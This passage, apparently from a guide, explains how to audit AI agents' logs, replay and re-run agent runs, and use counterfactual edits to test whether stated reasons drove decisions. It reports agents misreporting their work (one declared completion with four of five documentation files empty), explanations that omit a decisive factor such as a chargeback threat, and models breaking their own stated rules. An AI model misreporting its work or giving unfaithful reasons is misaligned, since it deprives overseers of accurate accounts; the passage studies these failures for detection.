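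The agents this process produced could also misreport their own work. In 13 of the 33 runs that produced a working product with added features, the resulting agent reported outcomes that conflicted with its own logs or the state of the system. One of these agents was supposed to produce five kinds of documentation. In every test it left four of them empty but declared its run complete. It had passed every automatic check that its output was valid. AI agents helped label these failures, and the researchers reviewed the labels.

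The three studies give very different rates because they counted different things.

| Study | What counted as a problem | Share of reports |
|---|---|---|
| Smyth and colleagues | Claiming a complete file review, or not mentioning a gap, when files were unread | 622 of 1,140 (55%) |
| Yang and colleagues | Any false or unsupported claim about the work | 162 of 435 (37%) |
| Wang and colleagues | A claim of completion that the records contradict | 9 of 61 (15%) |

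The first study used jobs designed to tempt agents into cutting corners and counted silence as well as false claims. The second is the closest to ordinary work, at least for programmers, because its reports came from sessions in which people used agents for their own projects. The last counted only one kind of false claim.

A user with limited time should start with claims of completion. They were the most common problem among the claims Yang and colleagues classified, and they are the ones that lead people to stop checking. An agent's statement that it failed or skipped something deserves less suspicion, although the evidence for this in AgentSWE comes from only a few reports. How thoroughly to check should depend on the consequences of an error. A wrong count of pending tasks may do little harm, but a false claim that a security fix is live could leave a company open to attack.

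### Reasons that a record can rule out

The employee still can't tell whether the agent issued the refund because the parcel was lost, as it claimed. Smyth and colleagues distinguish false reports of actions, which they measured, from explanations that leave out what drove an answer. The employee can catch a false report of an action by checking whether the action appears in the tool records, but those records don't show how a particular sentence influenced a decision.

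A record can still rule some reasons out. If the agent had queried the carrier only after paying, the carrier's reply couldn't have caused the payment. The same would be true if the agent program had dropped the reply when shortening the context before step 4, unless the model had already written "lost" elsewhere in the context. The record would also expose a reason based on something that never happened, such as "I issued the refund because the customer had no past refunds."

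The reason the agent gave passes these tests, but so does the chargeback threat, and a more detailed log would not separate the two.

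## Replaying a run and re-running it from a chosen step

Besides reading the refund agent's log, the shop can use it to run the agent again and see whether it makes the same decision. Programmers debug ordinary software in a similar way.

### Record and replay in ordinary software

rr, a free debugger that began at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, can catch even timing bugs like the shop's double refund. It records one run and repeats it exactly.

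This is possible because processors are mostly deterministic, as *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) explains. A program's behaviour varies between runs because it receives different outside data, such as files and network messages, and because the operating system switches between parts of the program at different moments. rr records the data and the timing of the switches. To replay the run, it executes the program's instructions again and supplies each recorded input at the point where it originally arrived.

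rr doesn't repeat the program's effects on the outside world. When the replayed program tries to write to a file, rr skips the operation and returns the recorded result. If rr had been recording when two copies of the refund program paid the same customer twice, a programmer could replay the double refund as often as necessary. Pausing between the check and the payment would not change the timing, and no money would move.

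With rr, recording and replay each took less than twice the normal running time on the applications that O'Callahan and colleagues considered important. Programs that do many things at once slow down much more, because rr runs only one part of a program at a time.

The shop could use rr on its agent program but not on a hosted model. The program receives the model's output as outside input, so replaying a recording can only repeat that output.

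### Three kinds of replay

People use the word "replay" for three different things that a programmer can do with an agent's run record.

| Kind | What happens at step 4 of the refund run | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Playback | The agent program takes the refund request from the log and doesn't call the model. | What happened, and does the ordinary code still handle it the same way? |
| Unchanged re-run | The model receives the same context and decides again. | How often does the model issue a refund in this situation? |
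| Edited re-run | The model decides again after the programmer has changed one earlier step. | Does the change affect what the agent does next? |

Playback is useful for testing the ordinary code around the model. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) describes a tool that can play back most of a run while executing new code for one part of it. In one of its six test incidents, an agent asked to sell about $1,000 of shares instead sells 1,000 shares, worth about $190,000. A programmer who has added a limit to the trading tool can play back the model's faulty order and confirm that the new code blocks it. The shop could test a new check on late refunds in the same way, without calling the model.

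Playback can't test the agent's stated reason, because the model makes no decisions during it. Suppose the employee changed the carrier's reply in the log from "lost" to "in transit" and played the run back. Step 4 would still contain the refund request, because the agent program would copy it from the log. Someone who mistook this for a re-run might conclude that the carrier's report hadn't mattered.

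A re-run from the middle usually starts by playing back the earlier steps. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents SymTrace, a system built for teams of agents. SymTrace restarts the agents and feeds them the recorded model outputs and tool results up to a chosen step. It compares each new request with the recorded one and stops if they differ, so it would catch the employee's edit. From the chosen step on, the model and the tools run live.

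Luan and colleagues tried this on 536 failed runs of web tasks. The same failure occurred in 68% of attempts when they restarted the task from the beginning, and in 81% when they played the run back to just before the failure and continued from there. The advantage was about 10 percentage points when SymTrace could play back only two or three steps, and about 26 when it could play back at least nine. Another model judged whether two failures were the same, and a check of 72 of its judgments confirmed 64.

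The shop can re-run its agent even if the model is hosted, because it only has to send the saved context again. But the provider must still offer the same model version and accept any encrypted reasoning in the saved context. Someone who uses an agent through a chat window usually can't do any of this.

### Runs that recover by chance

An agent that succeeds after someone edits a step might have succeeded without the edit. Luan and colleagues repeated 54 successful runs three times each with the same settings, at temperature 0. Of the 162 repeats, 85 failed, and 39 of the 54 tasks failed at least once. Some failed runs also succeeded on a second or third try, but only 6.9% of the 536 did.

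A successful re-run may not have solved the original problem. In one task, the agents had to find out how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve, and they failed because the web pages they retrieved didn't contain the observations they needed. In one re-run, the agents gave the accepted answer, 30%, but they still hadn't found the observations and acknowledged that they were relying on general historical patterns.

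A fair test therefore compares the edited re-runs with unchanged ones. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) does this in a simulated back office of an online shop. A model reads the record of a failed run, picks a step and proposes one replacement action. The original agent then continues from that step five times after the replacement and five times after its own action. The model's score is the difference between the two success rates. If four of five runs succeed with the replacement and one of five without it, the model scores 80 − 20 = 60 points.

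Grok 4.7 scored highest of the 13 models, averaging 51.3 points over 62 failures, but the differences between models were too small to rank them. The chosen failures were ones the agents rarely recovered from on their own, with an average success rate of 3.5% when nothing was changed.

Canale and Soulis point out that an action that rescues a run may not correct the original mistake. An agent that looked up the wrong customer at step 2 might still finish the job if someone made it look up the right one at step 6. The re-runs would show that step 6 was a good place to intervene, but the mistake happened at step 2.

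### Restoring the same situation

A re-run is informative only if the agent faces the same situation as before. The shop can restore the context from a complete log, but the agent's decisions also depend on what its tools return, which may be different the second time.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, measured how often recorded runs could be reproduced in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps, such as a phone and a music service, that agents operate by writing code. They took all 71 failed runs from an older collection and reran the recorded code without calling a model. They tested each run with the declared settings, and then with an added step that reset the random number generator before every interaction. They ran each version twice and counted a run as reproduced only if both attempts matched the original.

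| What had to match | Declared settings | Generator reset before each step |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and test results | 42 of 71 | 68 of 71 |
| Database changes and test results | 66 of 71 | 70 of 71 |
| Test results only | 70 of 71 | 70 of 71 |

Under the strictest check, resetting the generator let 26 more runs pass. That number fell to four when Liu and Lu ignored the printed output, because most of the mismatches came from the expiry times of login tokens, the temporary codes that prove a user has logged in. Ignoring such differences is reasonable when the code is fixed, but a live agent would read the changed text and might react to it. One run did not finish within the time limit, so its final state is unknown.

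The gap disappeared when only the test results had to match, but the four runs still had different data in the simulated phone's database. A replay of a failed run can fail too, even with the wrong data in the database, so matching results are weak evidence of an accurate replay.

Two versions of a run can end with matching databases and still differ in hidden state, which is information that affects what happens next but that the comparison doesn't cover. Liu and Lu found a run for which both versions passed every check and ended with the same data. They then executed the same extra program in each, which logged out with the current login token and tried to add a playlist with an earlier one. Under the declared settings, the two tokens were different, so the earlier one still worked. With the generator reset, the tokens were identical, so logging out had cancelled both and the app refused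 the request. The study used one old version of AppWorld and runs by a 2024 model, so it shows that such differences exist but not how common they are.

Comparing restored copies with each other can also miss hidden state. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) tested this with simulated tools that failed at random, saving 24 states and restoring each one five times. The five copies always agreed with each other, but they behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states didn't include the random number generator's position in its sequence, so every copy started from the same wrong position. Saving and restoring that position made all 24 match the original run.

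The shop should therefore compare its re-runs with the recorded run as well as with each other. It can't expect a hosted model's output to match exactly, but it can require the tools to return the recorded results, and it can count how often the model repeats its recorded action.

### Keeping re-runs away from real money

More seriously, if the shop re-ran step 4 twenty times with the live payment tool, it could send the customer another $9,600. Re-runs should therefore take place in a sandbox, an isolated copy of the systems in which actions have no outside consequences. A stand-in for the payment tool can return "accepted" without paying, and a stand-in for the carrier can return "lost" even if the parcel has since turned up.

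Stand-ins like these can only repeat recorded answers. If the agent made a new query in a re-run, such as looking up what else the customer had bought, the sandbox would need a realistic copy of the shop's data to answer it. Live services aren't a safe substitute. In one of Luan and colleagues' re-runs, Wikipedia refused a request that it had answered in the original run.

The data also has to match the step from which the run restarts. If an agent has deleted a folder and the shop restores only the context from before the deletion, the context will indicate that the folder exists, but the model's tools won't find it. The original agent never faced that mismatch, so the re-run would be a poor guide to the original decision.

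### Finding the step that settled the outcome

Shah's *Causal Agent Replay* uses re-runs to find where a run went wrong. At a chosen step, the system can let the model decide again, force a particular action, replace a tool's result, edit the history or switch to another model. The basic test keeps every earlier step as recorded, lets the model decide again at the chosen step and every step after it, and repeats this many times to estimate how often the run ends badly.

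In an invented example, a user asks an agent to delete the folder "photos-old", and the agent deletes "photos" instead. The user restores the run in a sandbox and re-runs it 20 times from each of three steps.

| Step | What the agent did in the original run | Re-runs from here that delete "photos" | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Listed the folders | 6 of 20 | 15% to 52% |
| 3 | Wrote a plan to delete "photos" | 7 of 20 | 18% to 57% |
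| 4 | Carried out the plan | 20 of 20 | 84% to 100% |

The last column gives the Wilson interval, a range of underlying rates reasonably consistent with the count, to allow for the small number of re-runs. For step 3, the observed rate is 0.35 over 20 re-runs. The calculation uses 1.96, the standard value for 95% confidence.

```
centre     = (0.35 + 1.96²/40) / (1 + 1.96²/20)                       = 0.374
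half-width = 1.96 × √(0.35 × 0.65/20 + 1.96²/1600) / (1 + 1.96²/20)   = 0.193
```

Subtracting and adding the half-width gives 18% and 57%.

Step 2 looks at least as important as step 3, although listing the folders was harmless. Re-running from step 2 also lets the model write a new plan at step 3, which gives it another chance to avoid the mistake. Any step before the real decision will look important for the same reason, so choosing the step with the largest effect doesn't work.

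Shah's solution is to take the latest step at which deciding again still clearly changes the outcome. Here that is step 3, where 13 of 20 re-runs avoided the mistake, while none did from step 4. The agent therefore settled on deleting "photos" when it wrote its plan, and step 4 only carried it out. Step 3 is the place to look for a remedy, perhaps by making the agent repeat the folder's name and wait for approval.

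Testing every step of a 40-step run, with 20 re-runs from each step, would take about 16,400 model calls if each re-run continued to step 40. The user can avoid most of these calls by starting at the harmful action and working backwards, because the search can stop at the first step where the outcome changes. In the folder example, 40 re-runs would have been enough.

*Knowledge-Based Zero-Replay Debugging of Multi-Agent LLM Traces* (Cha, Weon and Kang, 2026) instead trains a small program to predict which steps are worth re-running, using clues such as a step's type and its connections to other steps. On kinds of run it hadn't seen in training, the program's five picks per run included 93% of the most influential steps, compared with 45% for five random picks. Most of the runs came from adapted question-and-answer or programming datasets, so the program may do worse on real agents.

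### Failures with more than one cause

Looking for the single step that caused a failure can mislead when the failure required two mistakes. Suppose that in the original run the agent skipped a backup and later deleted the wrong folder, and the user lost photos only because it did both. Suppose also that the model has a 30% chance of repeating each mistake if it decides again.

| Mistakes kept from the original run | Chance of losing the photos |
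|---|---|
| Neither | 30% × 30% = 9% |
| Only the skipped backup | 30% |
| Only the wrong folder | 30% |
| Both | 100% |

The basic test assigns too much blame in total. Re-running the agent from the backup step lowers the chance of loss from 100% to 9%, an effect of 91 points. Re-running it from the folder step lowers the chance to 30%, an effect of 70 points. These effects add up to 161 points, but the two mistakes together can account for at most the 91 points between 9% and 100%.

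Shah divides the blame with Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a joint result among those who contributed to it. The method adds the mistakes one at a time, in every possible order, and averages what each adds. If the skipped backup comes first, it adds 21 points (from 9% to 30%), and the wrong folder adds the remaining 70. If the wrong folder comes first, it adds 21 and the skipped backup adds 70. Each mistake therefore averages 45.5 points, and the two shares add up to the total increase of 91.

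A long run has too many possible orders to try them all, so Shah's system samples some at random. In a test with the same structure as this example plus one irrelevant step, it gave the two responsible steps scores of 0.44 and 0.45 and the irrelevant step about 0. The total before rounding was 0.909, and the correct value was 0.91.

Shah built the right answer into this test and into another, which had a single decisive step that the basic method found. Both tests used small artificial models of a run instead of a real language model. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that Shah also gives no figure for how accurately the system restores a run, so its accuracy on real agents is unknown.

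### Naming the faulty step from the record alone

It is cheaper to give a language model the record of a failed run and ask which step caused the failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced a test called Who&When, with 184 failed runs in which people had labelled the decisive mistake. The best methods at the time found the labelled step only about 14% of the time.

Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. The models found the right step in 43% to 52% of the short runs, which average about nine steps, and in 25% to 39% of the long ones. A random guess is right in 13.5% of short runs and 5.2% of long ones, according to Cha and colleagues. The percentages for the long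 runs are consistent with a sample of only 28 runs, which would put the best and worst models four runs apart.

Helping the model follow information through the run also improves accuracy. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first maps which steps use results from earlier ones. In one run, an agent retrieved a film ranking, a second agent overlooked *Demon Slayer* in it, and the final answer was five films instead of six. DeFA traced the wrong count back to the step where the second agent misread the ranking. It found the labelled step in up to 52.7% of all 184 runs, while the simplest methods found it in 15% to 38% with the same models.

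DeFA scored 80.3% on another test, Who&When Pro. According to *ReCast* (2026), the test's creators inserted a single error into each of many successful runs and kept the runs that then failed, so they knew which step had caused each failure without relying on people's judgment. Most of DeFA's improvement over the older test probably comes from the errors being easier to spot, because a model that was simply shown the whole record also scored about 70%, compared with less than 20% on the older test.

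High scores can also come from guessing. Canale and Soulis cite a study in which always blaming the last step was correct 67% to 96% of the time on existing tests. On failures where a re-run could confirm the decisive step, the same guess did little better than chance. In Canale and Soulis's own test, a strong model scored 17.1 points lower when it was made to intervene at the last step.

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who blames a failure on something in an agent's history should support the claim with a re-run, or with a method already checked against re-runs. This seems right for decisions that matter, but reading the record is still a sensible way to choose which steps to re-run first.

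### Editing the reasoning trace

A re-run can also test whether an agent's written reasoning affects what it does. In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) replaced the first step of an agent's reasoning with a statement that contradicted it, let the agent continue, and checked whether the final answer changed. The agent used GPT-4o, an older model, and a second model compared the answers.

| Type of question | Answers that stayed essentially the same |
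|---|---|
| General knowledge | 92% |
| Science | 96% |
| Mathematics | 20% |

In one case, Khanzadeh started the agent's reasoning with the claim that humans do not cause climate change, and the agent still gave nearly the same answer as before. Khanzadeh concludes that such reasoning is often "theater" and that the model's existing knowledge determines the answer. The result for mathematics fits METR's finding that reasoning traces are most informative when the model needs the written steps to reach the answer.

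The experiment doesn't support so strong a conclusion. Khanzadeh reports that the agent often noticed the contradiction in a later step and returned to its original view. An agent that does this has read the planted statement and rejected it, so its reasoning may be working well. The original, correct statement might still have contributed to the original answer. The paper also describes 500 questions in one place and 30 audits in another. The three percentages can't all come from 30 audits, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

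An edit is more informative when the answer changes, because the written step must have had some influence. Suppose the shop ran an open-weight model and changed "Carrier has it as lost" in the agent's trace to "Carrier has it as in transit". If the agent then refused the refund in most re-runs, but paid it in most re-runs with the original sentence, the shop would know that this sentence could affect the decision. If the agent paid anyway, the shop would learn much less, because the carrier's real reply would still be in the context and the model could have used it to correct the false sentence. Most users of hosted models can't edit the trace this way.

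### Twenty refunds from the same context

Suppose the shop restores the refund run in a sandbox and re-runs it 20 times from each of steps 2, 3 and 4 without changing anything. The agent refunds the $480 every time.

The shop has learned that the refund wasn't a fluke, which one recorded run couldn't have shown. With 20 refunds out of 20, the Wilson interval for the refund rate runs from 84% to 100%, so the agent would nearly always pay in this situation. But Shah's rule selects the latest step at which deciding again changes the outcome, and here no step does, so the rule can't identify one.

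Having the model decide again shows where chance affected a run, and chance played little part in this one. Even in the folder example, where step 3 stood out, the re-runs don't explain why the model sometimes chose the wrong folder. The 13 re-runs that avoided the mistake and the 7 that repeated it started from the same context, so nothing in that context can explain the difference.

The 20 refunds leave the shop's question open too, because both the word "lost" and the chargeback threat were in the context each time.

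## Testing a stated reason by changing the facts

The shop can use a counterfactual test to find out whether the carrier's report or the chargeback threat led to the refund. It changes one fact in the context and checks whether the decision changes. The shop can choose that fact from the agent's explanation. If the agent issued the refund because the carrier had marked the parcel lost, it should refuse when the carrier reports that the parcel has arrived.

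### From a reason to a prediction

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) used tests like this to investigate thousands of unexpected responses by language models. In one case, the open-weight model Gemma-3-27B was explaining an animation script that contained this function.

```
function randomNum(max, min) {
  return Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min;
}
```

`Math.random()` gives a fraction between 0 and 1, so `randomNum(10, 2)` picks a whole number from 0 to 9 and adds 2. The result is between 2 and 11, but Gemma wrote that it was between 2 and 9. The names "max" and "min" may have caused the mistake. If so, renaming them should prevent it. The researchers changed the names to "a" and "b", kept the arithmetic the same and collected 30 answers to each version. Gemma misstated the range in 26 of 30 answers with the original names and in 1 of 30 with the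 new ones.

The shop can test its agent's reason in five steps.

1. Turn the reason into a prediction. Here, the agent should rarely refund a late order when the carrier reports "delivered".
2. Decide what will count as a refund before running anything. A tool call that pays $480 counts, but a promise in the reply doesn't.
3. Change the named fact everywhere it appears in the context, and change nothing else. If the agent wrote a progress update after step 3 of its run that mentions the lost parcel, the shop has to edit that too.
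4. Make a separate control edit of about the same length in the same place, using a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the last digit of the parcel number.
5. Run the original and both edited versions equally often, and compare the refund rates.

The control edit is necessary because models can react to trivial changes. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that removing a comma can change a model's output. If changing the parcel number lowered the refund rate as much as changing the status did, the shop would have learned only that editing the carrier's reply can change the agent's behavior.

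The unedited runs are also needed, because they show how often a model makes the same choice without the edit. In *What Would Falsify It?*, Eftekharizadeh (2026) added an expert's endorsement of a wrong option to multiple-choice questions. Three models chose that option about 22% of the time without the endorsement, and adding it raised the rate by 64 to 68 percentage points. Someone who looked only at the runs with the endorsement would have seen a rate of nearly 90% and attributed all of those choices to the expert's influence, including those the models would have made anyway.

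Karvonen and colleagues had an AI agent design the edits and examine the results. A complete investigation involved 5 to 15 edits and cost about $1 to $2 for that agent, not counting the cost of running the model under study.

### What a chat window allows

A person with only a chat window can't edit the carrier's reply in a past run, but can ask the model the same question again with one fact changed. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (Madsen, Chandar and Reddy, 2024) introduces a check that needs only a chat window. In the paper's example, Llama 2 reads a résumé and says the candidate is not a good fit for a senior programming job. The user asks for an edit of five words or less that would change the answer to yes, and the model replaces a bachelor's degree in biology with one in computer science. The user then opens a new chat, pastes in the edited résumé and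 asks the original question. The model answers yes, so its claim about what would change the decision was correct.

The new chat is essential. In the old one, the model might answer yes only because the user had just asked for an edit that produces a yes.

Madsen and colleagues note that a failed check is less informative than a successful one, since the model might have produced a better edit with different wording or on another try. They also found that success depended on the model, the task and the kind of explanation. The largest Llama 2 model could reliably write such edits for film reviews but not for the other three tasks. The models they tested date from 2023, so the procedure is more useful today than the scores.

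The shop's employee could paste the refund rule, the order details, the carrier's status and the customer's message into a new chat and ask whether to pay the refund, then do the same with a different status. This would give a rough idea of what the model reacts to. But it only tests the model's judgment in a chat, and SafeActBench found a large gap between what agents judge correctly and what they do with tools. The chat would also lack the agent's standing instructions and earlier tool calls.

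To test the agent itself, the shop needs a run it can restore and a stand-in for the payment tool. With hosted models, editing an earlier message can make the model's encrypted reasoning unusable. If that happens, the shop should remove the reasoning from the unedited runs too. Otherwise, a change in the refund rate could come from the missing reasoning rather than from the edit.

### Four versions of the refund

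In its explanation, the agent mentions only the carrier's report, but the employee has read the customer's message and suspects that the threat influenced the decision. To test both facts, separately and together, the shop restores the context at step 4 and creates four versions. The carrier's status is either "lost" or "delivered", and the message either contains the threat or replaces it with a sentence of the same length saying that the customer placed the order on a phone. The model decides 20 times on each version. In this invented example, the control edits make no difference, and the refunds are as follows, with 95% Wilson intervals for the underlying rates.

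| Carrier's status | Customer threatens a chargeback | No threat |
|---|---|---|
| Lost | 20 of 20 (84% to 100%) | 19 of 20 (76% to 99%) |
| Delivered | 17 of 20 (64% to 95%) | 2 of 20 (3% to 30%) |

If the employee had changed only the carrier's status, refunds would have fallen from 20 to 17, which looks like a small effect or none. A drop that large would occur about one time in nine even if the status made no difference. Removing only the threat would have lowered refunds from 20 to 19, which suggests that the threat didn't matter either.

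Both conclusions are wrong. In the runs with neither fact, where the carrier reports "delivered" and nobody makes a threat, the agent gives a refund only 2 times in 20. Changing the status to "lost" raises the refund rate from 10% to 95%, and adding the threat instead raises it to 85%. Each fact is usually enough for a refund by itself, so removing one has little effect while the other is still there.

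The agent's explanation was therefore true but incomplete. The carrier's report was enough reason to pay, and so was a threat that the agent didn't mention.

The agent's earlier commitment, "I would not refund if it said delivered," also fails the test. When the customer made a threat, the agent gave a refund in 17 of 20 cases marked delivered. Without the threat, it kept the commitment in 18 of 20, so an employee who had tested the commitment only with a polite customer would have believed it.

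Agents break their own stated rules in other settings too. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, studied agents playing poker in a simulator that could calculate the right action for every decision. Agents sometimes estimated the inputs correctly and restated their rule, but then drew a conclusion that contradicted it. Telling the agent to apply the rule mechanically reduced such errors from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%. The shop could try a similar instruction, though it would be safer to have the agent program block actions that break the rule.

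The next customer's parcel is in transit, and the shop still hasn't tested that status. The results for "delivered" are a strong warning, and 20 more runs with the status set to "in transit" would show whether it applies there too.

### When several facts are sufficient

Changing one fact at a time is a version of what philosophers call the but-for test. As *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) states it, one event caused another if the second would not have happened but for the first. The test fails when several sufficient causes are present at once, which is called overdetermination. *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) gives the example of two simultaneous fatal shots, where the victim would still have died if only one had been fired.

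The same paper describes a related problem called preemption, in which one sufficient cause prevents another from taking effect. Alice has bad credit and applies for a loan. The lender turns her down because she is a woman, without checking her credit. If Alice were a man, the lender would check the credit and refuse because it is bad. If her credit were good, the lender would still refuse because she is a woman. Changing either fact alone would not change the decision, although only her gender played a part in it.

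Under the paper's definition, we find the real cause by holding an intermediate step at its actual value while changing another fact. Alice didn't fail a credit check, because there wasn't one. If we hold that fixed and change her gender, the lender grants the loan, so her gender counts as a cause. Changing her credit under the same condition doesn't affect the lender's decision.

A table of Alice's four possible cases would have the same pattern as the refund table, with one outcome in three cells and the opposite in the fourth. The refund table therefore can't show whether the model weighed both facts or whether the threat decided the outcome before the carrier's report could affect it. An investigator could look for a credit check in the lender's files, but any corresponding step in the refund decision is inside the model.

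Testing every combination also takes many runs. Each additional fact with two possible values doubles the number of versions, so five facts need 32 versions and, at 20 runs each, 640 runs. The employee has to choose which facts are most likely to be the cause, and another model can help. Karvonen and colleagues described odd behaviours from four published cases to two older Claude models and asked them to guess the causes, which researchers had already found. For every case and model, the published cause was among the first three guesses in at least 6 of 10 attempts. Thinking of possible causes is fairly easy, so most of the effort should go into testing them.

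### Supplying a fact that the model says is missing

An agent often explains a refusal by saying that something is missing. If the agent said it refused the next customer because the carrier hadn't confirmed the loss, the shop could add a confirmation and see whether the agent then paid.

*Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* (Rastogi, 2026) applied this kind of test to small open-weight models. Each model received a question and several candidate answers, each with a short profile. It chose one candidate, then named a fact missing from the profile of a candidate it had rejected. In one case, Llama-3.1-8B had to choose the film whose director died later. It rejected *The Hole in the Wall* and gave as its reason that the profile didn't mention the director's death. Rastogi added a sentence saying that the director had died in 2010 and asked again in a new prompt.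 The model switched to that film and cited the new sentence. When Rastogi instead added an irrelevant sentence about Chilean football, the model kept its original answer. The added date was false, but this didn't affect the test, because the model's stated reason was only that the profile didn't mention the death.

The largest statistically significant effect came from about 380 cases with three models and four candidates per question. In 25 cases, only the missing fact made the model switch to the edited candidate, and in 7 cases only the irrelevant sentence did. The odds ratio is 25/7, or 3.57, with a 95% interval from 1.54 to 8.26. In the remaining cases, more than nine in ten, the two sentences had the same effect. The stated reason therefore had some influence on average, but the missing fact rarely had more effect than the irrelevant sentence.

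The result did not replicate on a second set of three models, where the counts were 10 and 6. These counts are too small to tell whether the effect was absent or the test missed it. The original result is also in some doubt, because the relevant and irrelevant sentences differed in fluency. In the third of cases where the sentences were most similar in fluency, the odds ratio fell to 2.00, which could be due to chance.

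Checking the model's specific complaints against the profile took less work and revealed more. About 32% of them were false, because the profile already contained the supposedly missing fact. The employee could catch such a mistake by reading the carrier's reply, without re-running anything.

Two of Rastogi's other findings matter for designing a test. With six candidates per question, adding an irrelevant sentence to a profile drew the model to that candidate more often when the model had criticized the profile than when it hadn't mentioned it (36 cases against 9). A control edit in a different part of the context can therefore give a misleading comparison. Rastogi also found that the program for reading the models' answers had recorded the option a model had just rejected in 17.1% of the responses that could be checked. Without the correction, the paper would have reported six significant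 results instead of four. Counting refund requests is easier than interpreting free text, but somebody should still read a sample of the outputs.

### Whether explanations help people predict behaviour

The four-version test checks only one explanation. The shop might also want to know how far it can rely on the model's explanations in general. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) propose that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases.

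Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. For example, a model read a description of a patient, decided whether the patient had heart disease and explained its decision. A second model, the predictor, saw the description and the decision, then a description of a similar patient who differed in one or two details, such as age. It predicted the first model's answer for the new patient twice, once without the explanation and once with it. The researchers used 7,000 pairs of similar cases from seven datasets on subjects such as health, income and moral dilemmas, and averaged the results over five predictors.

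They measure the normalized simulatability gain, which is the share of the possible improvement in predictors' accuracy that the explanations produce. If predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 78% with them, the gain is 8/30, or about 0.27.

```
gain = (accuracy with explanation - accuracy without) / (1 - accuracy without)
     = (0.78 - 0.70) / (1 - 0.70)
     = 0.08 / 0.30
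     = 0.27
```

The predictors got 30 of every 100 cases wrong without the explanations and 22 wrong with them, a 27% reduction in errors. A gain of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and a negative gain would mean that the explanations made the predictions less accurate.

All 18 models had positive gains, from 11% to 37%. The average gain was 43% for questions about diabetes and 6% for moral dilemmas. A gain of 100% isn't achievable, because models sometimes give different answers to the same question. Mayne and colleagues estimated that the best possible gain for one model, Qwen3-32B, was about 78%. Its actual gain was 36%, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

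Any plausible explanation might help a predictor, whichever model wrote it. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer (Claude instead of GPT-5, for example). The models' own explanations helped more in all five model families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 family, the gain was 35.9% with the model's own explanations and 31.7% with another model's. Across the families, the substitutes provided 88% to 95% of the benefit. So most of what the predictors learned was something another capable model could have worked out from the question and the answer.

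Mayne and colleagues interpret the small remaining advantage as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves. Karvonen and colleagues found no such evidence in a different test. They trained two models with 8 billion weights each to predict how edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. When one model was trained on data about the other, it predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model did. The results don't directly conflict, since one study used free-form explanations from models with no special training and the other used yes-or-no predictions from small models trained for the task. But neither result suggests that a model has a large advantage in explaining itself, so an employee could reasonably ask a second model why the agent paid and compare the answers.

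Despite the average gain, 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, were what Mayne and colleagues call highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors made the wrong prediction after reading them. In one moral dilemma, a car will kill four men if it continues straight and four women if it swerves. GPT-5.2 chose to continue and explained that, with the numbers equal, it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, GPT-5.2 chose to swerve. The men died in both versions, which fits a preference for saving the women much better than its stated principle. Each model answered each question only once, so chance could have produced this reversal, although Claude Opus 4.5 did something similar on the same question.

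The gain is a less natural measure when the behaviour is easy to predict. If the shop's agent refunded every late order, predictors would soon be right every time without an explanation, so even a perfect explanation couldn't improve their accuracy. In a milder case, *Self-CTRL* (2026) trained a model to behave in line with its own explanations. Predictors who didn't see the explanations then improved from 73.0% to 78.5%, which left less for the explanations to add. The choice of predictor also matters. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that language models acting as predictors can bypass the explanations they are supposed to use.

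### Edits that change more than one thing

Changing "lost" to "delivered" also makes the carrier's record contradict the customer, who wrote that the order never arrived. When the agent then refuses, it may be following the refund rule, or it may be treating the complaint as false. "In transit" would be a better edit because it is consistent with the complaint. Removing the threat also makes the message less angry. To find out whether the threat or the anger has the effect, the shop could test an equally angry message that doesn't mention the bank.

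Karvonen and colleagues used a language model to flag edits that changed several things at once. They also gave an agent a description of each edit, had it make the edit again in its own words, and checked whether the effect recurred. Each check eliminated about a tenth of the cases, even though a capable model had designed the edits.

Mayne and colleagues have the opposite worry about edits that change only one fact, since a model's decision may depend on a combination of facts. They also found that an earlier method of automatically generating edits could produce medically inconsistent patients. They took their comparison cases from real data, which gave them realistic combinations but less control over what changed. The shop's four versions are a compromise that controls each edit and also tests the combination.

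Unrealistic edits can cause problems. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that odd-looking input may make a model refuse a task it would normally do. Mayne and colleagues occasionally saw signs that a model had recognised their questions as a test. A model may also give the same answer after an edit because it relies on what it learned in training. For instance, sentiment classifiers may still call a review positive or negative after someone removes every word that expresses a feeling.

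Small samples are easier to fix. Suppose the refund rates in the table are exact and the employee runs each version once. The chance of seeing the typical pattern, with three refunds and one refusal in the right place, is 1.00 × 0.95 × 0.85 × 0.90, or 73%, so more than a quarter of such tests would show a different pattern. Twenty runs per version are enough to reveal the large effects, but not to decide whether the drop from 20 refunds to 17 was real. If the shop ran each version 60 times and refunds fell from 60 to 51, the same percentage drop, chance alone would produce a drop that large only about one time in 700.

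### Two ways to score an incomplete reason

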